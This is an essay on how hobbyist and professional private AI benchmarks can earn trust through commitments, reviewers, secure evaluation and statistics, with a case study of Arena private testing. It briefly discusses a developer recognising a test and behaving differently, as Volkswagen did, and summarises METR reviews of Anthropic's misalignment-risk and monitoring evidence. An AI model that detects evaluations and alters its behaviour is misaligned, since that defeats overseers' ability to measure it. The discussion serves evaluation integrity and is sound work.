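The hobbyist could start by publishing a design statement next to the statement of financial interests. It would explain what the test is for, who should care about the scores (home cooks, say, but not food chemists), how many questions of each kind it has, where they came from and what counts as a correct answer. Readers could then ignore a test that is irrelevant to their needs. The statement wouldn't prove that the hidden questions match the description, but readers could see any mismatch if the evaluator ever published them.

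An evaluator can disclose too much about the method. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of Volkswagen cars that recognised the official US emissions test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. Outside the test, the software let the pollution controls underperform. An AI company could similarly recognise a hobbyist's test from a published system prompt. This would hardly be worth the trouble for a small leaderboard, but a cautious evaluator can describe the prompt while it is in use and publish the exact wording after replacing it.

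An evaluator can also disclose the number of questions, the number of runs and a margin of error for each score while revealing very little about the test. If a model passes 48 of the 64 recipe questions, its 95% Wilson interval runs from 63% to 84%. That range accounts for luck in the choice of questions but not for marking errors, and the hobbyist could calculate it just as easily from a made-up score.

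A grid of passes and fails, with a row for each model and a column for each numbered question, is more useful still and contains no question text. Readers can compare two models question by question and look for oddities, such as a question that weak models pass and strong ones fail. The columns should be in a different order from the questions the program sends, or a company could match the grid to its logs and see which of its answers were wrong.

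### Samples, logs and retired questions

If an evaluator publishes ten sample questions chosen at random, readers can draw conclusions about the other 54, but they have to believe that the draw was random. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, solve this with a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule. A hobbyist could number the questions, announce that next Friday's beacon value will choose the sample, and let anyone repeat the calculation. The hobbyist would then have to replace the ten published questions.

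An evaluator can publish a change log, which is a dated list of changes to the questions, answers, weights and settings. With one, UserBenchmark's readers would not have had to search archived web pages for changes. The evaluator can still leave changes out, so a log mostly protects readers from innocent confusion rather than deliberate omissions.

Corrections belong in the log too. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes that anyone who finds a scoring bug should disclose it, fix it and rerun every model. A hobbyist can often avoid the reruns by keeping the models' raw answers. If only the answer key was wrong, regrading the saved answers is enough. If the question was bad, the hobbyist can drop it for every model and recalculate the scores.

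Kubi already publishes retired questions, which readers can solve and check for mistakes. Such mistakes can hide large differences between models. Cruz and Aji cite a study by Vendrow and colleagues (2025) of GSM8K, an open set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original test, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on a cleaned-up version. Outsiders could discover this only because they had the questions.

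Retired questions are evidence about the current ones only if the evaluator writes and retires questions consistently. An evaluator who quietly deletes the embarrassing questions and publishes the rest will look more careful than they are. Retiring questions at random and publishing them with the models' answers makes this kind of selection harder.

### A commitment for 64 questions

An evaluator can publish a digital fingerprint of a hidden file, called a commitment, and use it later to prove that nobody changed the file. This takes a short script and perhaps an hour, and nobody else has to cooperate.

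The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a standard program that turns any file into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The recipe tester would proceed like this:

1. Save each question in its own file, together with its answer, marking rule and number of points. If the file contained only the question, the evaluator could still change the answer later to help a favourite model.
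2. Add a salt, which is a long random string, to each file. Without it, an outsider who suspected that the test included a question about doubling a pancake recipe could fingerprint one guess after another until something matched.
3. Fingerprint each of the 64 files.
4. Join neighbouring fingerprints in pairs and fingerprint each pair, which gives 32 strings. Repeat this to get 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally one, called the root.
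5. Before testing any models, publish the root somewhere with a date that the evaluator can't alter.

Suppose the hobbyist retires question 23 a year later. They publish its file, including the salt, and six fingerprints from the tree, which cover question 24 and questions 21–22, 17–20, 25–32, 1–16 and 33–64. A reader fingerprints the file, joins the result to the fingerprint for question 24, and fingerprints the pair to get the fingerprint for questions 23–24. Repeating this step with each of the other five fingerprints in turn produces one for all 64 questions. If it matches the root from a year ago, question 23 was in the committed test in exactly this form.

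The other 63 questions stay secret. Six fingerprints are enough because each step up the tree doubles the number of questions covered, so a test with 1,024 questions would need only ten. For 64 questions, the hobbyist could also skip the tree and post all the fingerprints as a list, which takes up more space but is easier to explain.

All this shows that the test was unchanged, but not that it is fair or has stayed secret. The answer to question 23 may be wrong, every AI company may have trained on the question, and the evaluator may not have used it. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) point out in *TRUCE* that a dishonest evaluator could show an auditor a good set of questions and then test models on a poor one. They propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that the evaluation used the committed questions without revealing them, but few hobbyists could build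 one.

Wohnig and colleagues narrow the gap with less effort by also committing to the models' answers. Once the evaluator publishes a question, readers can put it to the same model and judge whether the published answer is plausible. Readers should also insist on a single root published in one place, because an evaluator could otherwise commit to five versions of a test and later reveal only the one with the ranking they like best.

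An evaluator who loses the salts can never open the commitment, which is a good reason to give someone else a copy.

### A second custodian

In the simplest arrangement, a friend stores an encrypted copy of the test that they can't read. This protects against a broken hard disk but proves no more than a commitment does.

A custodian who can read the test can also run it on two or three models from their own account. If the scores roughly match the published ones, the evaluator probably didn't invent the results or mix up the models. None of the easier measures checks this nearly as well. However, the custodian will repeat any mistakes in the answer key, and a second person could now leak the questions. A friend might also cover for the evaluator, so the check is more convincing if the custodian runs a rival leaderboard.

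Bucknall and colleagues suggest a more ambitious arrangement for professional evaluations, in which a neutral intermediary sees the whole process and tells each side what it needs to know. Detroit Edison's offer to show its test to a psychologist was a modest version of the same idea. Bucknall and colleagues recognise that AI companies may resist because they would have to give up some control.

### How much can a reviewer find by reading ten questions?

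Somebody has to read a test's questions to find errors in its answer key, because rerunning the test doesn't reveal them. A confidential reviewer can do this without publishing the questions.

Suppose 8 of the 64 recipe questions are faulty, and a reviewer reads 10 at random. The chance that all ten are sound is

(56/64) × (55/63) × … × (47/55) ≈ 0.24

so the reviewer finds at least one faulty question about 76% of the time. The table gives the same chance for other cases.

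| Questions read | 2 of 64 faulty | 4 of 64 faulty | 8 of 64 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 28% | 50% |
| 10 | 29% | 50% | 76% |
| 20 | 53% | 79% | 96% |
| 32 | 75% | 94% | Over 99% |

Checking ten random questions will probably expose a bad test, but it can easily miss a few mistakes in a fairly good one. If 16 of the 64 questions were faulty, the sample would miss them all only 4% of the time. If six were faulty, it would miss them all about a third of the time. A reviewer who finds a fault should read the remaining questions, because one fault in ten gives only a rough idea of the total.

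The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half, the 76% falls to 49%. This is a concern because the experts who vetted FrontierMath missed many errors. Reviewers will probably catch more if they solve each question before looking at the official answer.

Rajore and colleagues give an example of a much bigger audit, with 100 questions chosen at random from a large test. If only 95% of the test's questions are good, the chance that all 100 pass is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The evaluator first commits to every question, so they can't swap in better ones after learning which the auditor wants. The auditor then picks numbers at random, and the evaluator opens those files. The same hobbyist could do this with ten questions, but a sample of 100 would mean opening half of a 200-question test.

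### What reviewers with private access have found

Access to unpublished material can change what a reviewer of an AI company concludes. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the internal version of a report that Anthropic published in August 2026 on the risks from its own models. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was unlikely as of July. But its main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

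Someone who read only the public report could have accepted the right conclusion for the wrong reason. If the risk is low because of the models' limits, the conclusion may not hold for the next model.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. They disclosed this right and said that Anthropic had made no redactions and that none of their conclusions had changed during its review of the text.

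METR had more access in its next project but could publish less of what it saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still give its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

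The public and private versions of Anthropic's report could differ in tone without contradicting each other. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, which is compatible with the public wording, but many readers of that wording would have imagined a lower number.

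These reviews dealt with a company's account of itself, so they are only a rough guide to hidden benchmarks, but their terms are easy to copy. A hobbyist and a reviewer could agree beforehand that the reviewer will publish the verdict whatever it is, and that the hobbyist may redact only the text of questions. The reviewer would state how many questions they read, who chose them and whether the hobbyist redacted anything. If the hobbyist then fixes some mistakes, the reviewer can revise the review and publish both versions with a list of the differences, as METR (2026) did with its review of an earlier Anthropic report.

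### Hiding the questions from the company

Even with a careful reviewer, AI companies can still see the questions that an evaluator sends them. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as part of a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. The company wants to protect its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the evaluator the questions. Some companies offer "zero data retention" to certain customers, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify it.

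TRUCE, which Rajore and colleagues built at Microsoft Research India, is an open-source platform with five ways to run a private test. Hobbyists already use two of them when they send questions to a company's API or run a downloaded model at home. In another, the model's owner and the evaluator give the model and the test to a third party they both trust.

The remaining two methods don't require that trust. The first is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look into. The company sends in an encrypted model, the evaluator sends in encrypted questions, and only the results come out. The second is secure multi-party computation, in which the two sides' computers exchange scrambled data and work out the score together without revealing the model or the questions to the other side.

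Rajore and colleagues tested both methods on a Llama model with seven billion parameters. Sealing the hardware added about 1% to the time per question. The cryptographic method took 12.3 seconds per question instead of 0.05, and the two computers exchanged about 39 gigabytes of data each time. At that rate, 64 short questions would take 13 minutes on the researchers' very fast connection and produce about 2.5 terabytes of traffic, enough to keep a 100-megabit home connection busy for more than two days.

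The sealed hardware seems cheap enough, but the model's owner has to take part, and a hobbyist can't compel it to. Even professional evaluators have little bargaining power, according to Bucknall and colleagues, because companies can refuse. A hobbyist testing a downloadable model doesn't need the extra protection.

The TRUCE experiments used public models and datasets, so they show that the technology works but not that companies will agree to use it. Bucknall and colleagues also discuss a demonstration by Trask and colleagues (2024) that used sealed hardware to protect both sides, but it could only run benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. For a hobbyist who relies on ordinary API access, the most useful invention would be a cryptographic guarantee that the company isn't logging the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on one.

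### Using each question once

PeerBench, the system that Wohnig and colleagues propose, makes leaks less harmful by using each question in only one roughly month-long round. A model can enter only if its developer released it before the evaluators wrote that round's questions, so it can't have trained on them.

The evaluators commit to their questions, run the models and commit to the answers. A randomness beacon then picks some questions for publication. Other evaluators check these questions against the commitments, rerun them on the models and investigate any large differences in the results. At the end of the round, the evaluators publish everything and rate the quality of each other's tests. Better-rated tests count for more in the models' final scores.

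This would be hard work for a hobbyist, who would have to write a whole new test for each round and review other people's. Evaluators must also put down a deposit, which they can lose for misconduct, and register with verifiable credentials, such as an institutional email address. DontPlanToEnd would probably have to give up some anonymity to join.

The rating system could also penalise a reviewer who alone notices a subtle mistake, because reviewers gain standing when their ratings are close to the group's final verdict. Wohnig and colleagues have put a prototype online but leave the design of a scoring system that resists collusion to future work.

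Cruz and Aji propose an LLM Olympiad that would work more like a school exam. Organisers would collect tasks in secret and publish a fingerprint of the encrypted set. Developers would submit their models, or promise not to change them, before anyone outside the task committee knew what kinds of task to expect. One team would then run every model with the same software, and the organisers would release the tasks and code afterwards.

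One person could not run this event, because Cruz and Aji want separate groups for the rules, the tasks, the testing and the report, so that nobody controls the whole process. Their suggested pilot has 5 to 10 tasks with 100 to 500 questions each, and their timetable adds up to roughly three to four months from the call for tasks to the results. They have not held such an event, but TREC, a series of evaluations for search systems, has used two of its parts, surprise topics and central judging, for years.

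A hobbyist could instead contribute a task, with a proposal of one or two pages. They could not compete in that round but would get public credit as a problem setter.

Hobbyists can also borrow an easy check from the plan by asking a few questions twice. Cruz and Aji give the example of a model that converts 3/4 to 75% on one run and 0.75% on another. Ordinary randomness can cause this, but if a model accessed through an API suddenly becomes much less consistent, the company may have changed it during the test.

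### Who would do all this?

Most hobbyists aren't paid for their tests, and documentation takes time they could spend testing new models. A commitment would not have kept oobabooga's old ranking up to date. The design statement, question counts and grid seem worth the time for almost anyone, since the evaluator can produce them once and update them with a script. A yearly review is a bigger request, because ten questions at 15 minutes each would take a volunteer two and a half hours, with little credit for the work.

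Hobbyists could review each other's tests, though two people who swap reviews have a reason to be lenient. Three people could avoid direct swaps by having A review B's test, B review C's and C review A's, but friendships among them could still bias the reviews.

Reviewers may also leak the questions, most likely by accident. *The Watermark Your Eval Set Still Needed*, a 2026 blog post about companies' internal tests, lists routine ways this happens, such as someone pasting a question into a bug report or into a chatbot whose provider keeps users' messages. A reviewer checking a difficult answer will naturally think of asking a chatbot, so the agreement should rule that out. Showing a reviewer only ten questions limits the damage, and the evaluator can retire those ten soon afterwards.

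The blog post recommends hiding a watermark in each question, such as an odd detail that no one would write naturally. If a new model later produces the detail unprompted, it has probably trained on the question. An evaluator could give each reviewer a different detail to find out whose copy leaked, but the altered copies would not match the original commitment, so the evaluator would have to commit to them too. A watermark reveals a leak only after a model has trained on the question, and a model may learn the answer without repeating the detail.

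Formal rules could cause more trouble than leaks do. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body might approve evaluators who meet a quality threshold. Accreditation could work well for institutes that test models for dangerous abilities. But if readers or websites came to expect it of every evaluator, Scale AI could hire someone to handle the paperwork, while llm2014 would probably stop publishing. Readers would then lose tests of subjects that no institution covers.

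Cruz and Aji use labels to handle a similar problem. Their Olympiad would admit models that run on a company's own servers but list them separately from models the organisers can run themselves, because the organisers can't see what happens on the company's servers. A hobbyist could similarly label a leaderboard without anyone's permission: "Committed on 3 March. One outside reviewer read ten random questions in June and found one wrong answer, now corrected. Nobody else has rerun the test."

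## How much should a private result count against an open one?

When a private test and an open benchmark rank two models in opposite orders, what readers should believe depends on how large the errors in each test are likely to be and how much harm a wrong choice would do. A label can show which checks the private test has passed, but that isn't enough to resolve the disagreement.

### Openness, secrecy or a mixture

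People who want tests to be fully open argue that any hidden part can conceal bias and favours whoever has privileged access to it. They would deal with contamination by constantly adding new questions. Truong and colleagues describe one such project, OpenAI's Evals, which began in 2023 and let anyone contribute tests to a public collection. OpenAI reviewed the contributions and gave people who wrote good ones access to GPT-4. The errors in FrontierMath are probably the best argument for full openness, since many more mathematicians could have looked for them if the problems had been public.

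However, some open tests are too expensive for most people to rerun. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) cites a cost of $40,000 for running nine models on nine benchmarks once, and $26,000 for testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Most readers of those results have to trust whoever paid for the run, although they can still check any public questions for mistakes.

Supporters of full secrecy argue that models can memorise almost anything they see, so an accurate score that nobody can reproduce is better than an inflated one that everybody can. Some would hide the marking rules as well as the questions. Truong and colleagues cite Bernheim and Whinston (1998), who found that when a contract can't cover everything that matters, it is often best to leave other terms open. For example, an evaluator could announce a safety test without deciding what score earns an A, so that developers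 can't aim for the minimum. But the evaluator could then set the threshold just below a favourite model's score, so readers would have to trust the evaluator a great deal.

Truong and colleagues' approach of keeping a test's content private but making its design public seems the most sensible of the three positions, because a developer can't memorise answers from a description of what the test measures. Even HELM, their example of a fully open benchmark, withholds some medical questions to protect patients' confidentiality.

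### Is a public design enough for a hobbyist?

Truong and colleagues' best examples of public design come from large institutions. NIST lets any company enter its face-recognition tests and analyses errors for different groups of people. It is also a government institute with no product to sell, so readers have some reason to trust it before they read its reports.

A hobbyist's design statement is often a paragraph long, with no evidence that the questions measure what it describes.

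A hobbyist could collect a little of this evidence. Suppose 30 readers each try a different pair of models on their own work for a month without looking at the leaderboard, and 20 of them prefer the model it ranks higher. That is a 67% success rate, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 49% to 81%, so the leaderboard may be no better than a coin toss. With 200 readers and about the same success rate, the interval would be 60% to 73%. Few hobbyists could recruit that many people, so for most of them, a public design can't support trust in a private result as it does for the SAT.

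### The scores that Chatbot Arena didn't publish

The operators of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, published their ranking method and much of their voting data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few companies could still test many versions of a model under code names and publish only the best result, which gave them an advantage that readers couldn't see in the published scores.

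Singh and colleagues studied about two million votes on 243 models, and sampled the site's comparisons in early 2025 to count the code-named versions. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding, for a total of 43. According to the final abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 versions then made one model public, and it ranked second.

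They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. But with margins that wide, the top scorer among 27 equally good models would score about 20 points too high on average.

Arena replied that the effect was much smaller, at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new users vote. It also objected to a claim that private testing could add 100 points, because that number came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores. This criticism was fair, since the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another, which can't both be right under the same assumptions.

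Arena also argued that private testing benefits everyone by helping companies find their best models. This is true if the chosen version really is better. Fresh votes will correct the score if that version was only lucky, but not if the company has tuned it to Arena's voters at the expense of other users. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test drawn from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would have reacted.

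Part of the dispute was about what counts as an open model. Arena said that Singh and colleagues had put open models' share of the data at only 8.8%, and that the real share was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues estimate 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download. Together that is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that had models on the leaderboard and thought Arena was showing one of those models too rarely. They disclosed both their affiliation and their complaint to Arena. Arena denied favouring anyone and said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It also promised to say so explicitly in future, which suggests that the earlier policy hadn't been clear. Singh and colleagues found no academic labs testing private versions.

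Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dates from April 2026. It still lets developers test several private versions of a model, with no fixed limit, and withdraw them. Arena sends the results to the developer and publishes a score only if the model becomes publicly available. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

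Arena did make other changes. It marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release, and it keeps a public list of retired models. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena sells evaluations to AI companies, according to its *FAQ*, so it has a financial reason to keep private testing attractive.

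Truong and colleagues conclude from this case that evaluators should also hide the rules for combining and reporting scores. Hiding them would not have solved the problem, because a company that receives 27 scores can pick the highest without knowing the formula. Readers needed a list of every version tested and its score. Hobbyists can easily publish such a list, including any models they left off the leaderboard and the reasons for leaving them off.

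### How much weight private tests get in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into a widely used Intelligence Index. In September, it doubled the share of private tests in the index to 40% to make the index harder for developers to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It raised the share to 45% in the next version. In version 5, announced on 27 October, tests with private questions or answers carry 60% of the weight (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

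| Private test | Maker | Size | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Artificial Analysis | 91 office tasks | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience | Artificial Analysis | 3,000 knowledge questions | 15% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition, a coding company | 132 coding tasks | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics researchers | 40 problems | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Zapier, a software company | 657 office workflows | 5% |

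None of these is a hobbyist test. Artificial Analysis wrote the tests that carry half of the private weight, so even here readers depend heavily on one evaluator's judgement. Good tests from other people may be hard to find. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much more about raising scores than anyone knows about creating meaningful benchmarks for the best models.

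Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model had widened from 3 points to 12. Developers of open-weights models may have trained more heavily for the old public tests. But version 5 also changed the tasks and how much each counts toward the score, and these models may be worse at the new tasks.

Daily News' *Questions Raised Over Frequent Methodology Changes to Artificial Analysis LLM Benchmarks* reports a Reddit user's complaint that Artificial Analysis changed its method twice in a week. The article argues that frequent, unannounced changes and the heavy weight on private tests make it nearly impossible for outsiders to check why scores have moved. Artificial Analysis announced versions 4.2, 4.3 and 5 and listed what had changed, so the complaint about unannounced changes seems unfair. The complaint about checking is stronger, because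 outsiders can't rerun most of the index, though they can use the published weights to rank models on the four open tests alone.

Artificial Analysis admits in its methodology that the index "may not apply directly to every use case", but is confident that it's more useful than any other combined measure. It has models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade AA-Briefcase to reduce favouritism, but this sends private marking criteria to all three companies.

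### An illustrative calculation

As an example with invented figures, suppose a reader wants to know how far model A leads model B in general ability. An open test with about 1,600 questions has a sampling error of 1 point if the models pass 80% of them. It also has a contamination error of 8 points, because one model may have seen more of the answers than the other. A hobbyist's private test has only about 16 questions, so its sampling error is 10 points, and the evaluator's bias adds an error of 6 points.

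If the errors are independent, their squares add up. The open test has an error variance of 8² + 1² = 65, and the private test has 6² + 10² = 136. The most accurate way to combine the two is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

private weight = (1/136) / (1/136 + 1/65) ≈ 32%

The private test therefore gets about a third of the weight, although it has only a hundredth as many questions. Suppose the open test puts model A five points ahead and the private one puts model B four points ahead. The combined estimate puts A ahead by about two points, with a standard error of 6.6, so the reader still doesn't know which model is better.

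With five private tests of the same size, the result depends on whether the evaluators make the same mistakes.

| Private evidence | Error variance | Weight of private evidence | Standard error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 136 | 32% | 6.6 points |
| Five tests with independent biases | 27.2 | 70% | 4.4 points |
| Five tests with the same bias | 56 | 54% | 5.5 points |

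Averaging five tests cuts the sampling variance from 100 to 20. It also cuts the bias variance from 36 to 7.2 if the tests' biases are independent, but leaves it at 36 if they all share the same bias. With a shared bias, even a thousand such tests would get no more than 64% of the weight.

A test five times as long by one evaluator would also have an error variance of 56, so five short tests by different people are better only if those people have different blind spots. Evaluators who all copy SimpleBench's style of trick question, or use the same model as a judge, will probably share some blind spots. Similar results from a novelist, an accountant and a programmer who wrote their questions separately are stronger evidence.

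The weights depend on guesses about the size of each error. If the contamination error were 4 points instead of 8, a single private test would get 11% of the weight, and if it were 16, it would get 65%. Nobody can look up these errors for a real test, so the calculation is mainly useful for checking whether a strong opinion about private tests depends on an unlikely assumption. The method also assumes that the errors are as likely to favour one model as the other. If a reader has good reason to think that only model A trained on the open test, they should lower A's score before combining the results.

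### Choosing a model for oneself

Someone who picks the wrong model for their own work can usually switch the next day, so they don't need much evidence. A private leaderboard can help them choose two or three models to try, as long as its maker cares about similar tasks. After that, their own work is the best test. The Decoder describes a critic of Arena who considered Claude 3.5 among the best models in day-to-day use, although Arena's ranking placed it well below the top.

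In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, the programmer ezyang recommends saving real tasks that a leading model fails and giving them to new models. This is an easy way to learn whether a new model can do something the old one couldn't.

A test made only of tasks the old model failed isn't a fair way to compare it with another model, because the old model starts with a score of zero. The other model could look better even if it fails just as often overall, but on different tasks. To avoid this, a user could save every tenth task, whether or not the model succeeds.

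### Claiming in public that one model is better

A public claim can influence thousands of people who haven't seen the test, so it needs more support. At a minimum, the evaluator should give the number of questions, the settings and a margin of error for the difference between the models. They should also publish all their results, not only the most flattering one.

Repeating the test on different days helps too. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues gave models the same set of just over 100 tests every day from 17 to 31 August 2026, for less than $50 a run. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 did best overall, but they often swapped places from one day to the next, so an evaluator who ran the tests only once could have named any of several models the winner in good faith.

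Large indexes can have the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 of the Intelligence Index with 58 points to GPT-6 Astra's 57. Three of the nine tests in the index have only 40, 66 and 70 tasks. If the models pass about half of these tasks and their results are independent, the choice of tasks in those three tests alone would give the lead a standard error of about 1.9 points. The error would be smaller if the models tend to fail the same tasks. So the index shows that the two models are close, but not that Claude Opus 5.5 is better. Readers also need to compare scores from the same version, because Artificial Analysis revises the set of tests, as the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka warns.

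A hobbyist who writes "Model A passed more of my 64 cooking questions than model B" needs only an accurate count. To say that A is better at cooking questions in general, they need a difference too large to be luck and preferably a similar result from someone else's questions. To say that A is the better model overall, they need tests of many other skills.

### Reporting a research result

Researchers build on each other's results, so other people need to be able to check them. A private score can support a paper's main finding, but it shouldn't be the only evidence. The researchers should also use at least one open test, or let an independent team run the private one.

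Using an open test doesn't make a result reproducible if the researchers leave out the settings. Artificial Analysis and Surge AI both use the 100 tasks in GDP.pdf, an open test of questions about long documents. But Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself and has an OpenAI model grade the answers, while Surge sends the original files and has a Google model grade them. Artificial Analysis therefore warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

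Publishing the method also lets opponents find mistakes. Arena could criticise the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* because Singh and colleagues had explained how it worked. If they had published only the claim that private testing adds 100 points, Arena would have had much less to criticise.

### Deciding on safety or regulation

A regulator who wrongly approves a dangerous model, or bans a safe one, can do far more harm than a reader who picks the wrong chatbot. A hobbyist's private score shouldn't settle a regulator's decision by itself. The regulator also needs evidence that the test predicts the relevant danger, a complete record of the runs, and confirmation from a second team with access to the questions. The developer should be able to challenge the method and the marking. NIST's tests show that a public body can provide much of this while keeping the test material secret.

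A hobbyist can still make an important discovery. If one person finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer can try the same prompt, so the hobbyist's reputation and the size of the test hardly matter. The hobbyist should report the prompt privately instead of posting it on a leaderboard.

A clean result is much less informative than a failure. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 20 hidden questions, the 95% Wilson interval for its failure rate runs from 0% to 16%, even if the questions are a fair sample of what attackers would ask. A regulator should therefore follow up quickly when a hobbyist reports dangerous answers, but give little weight to a report that found none.
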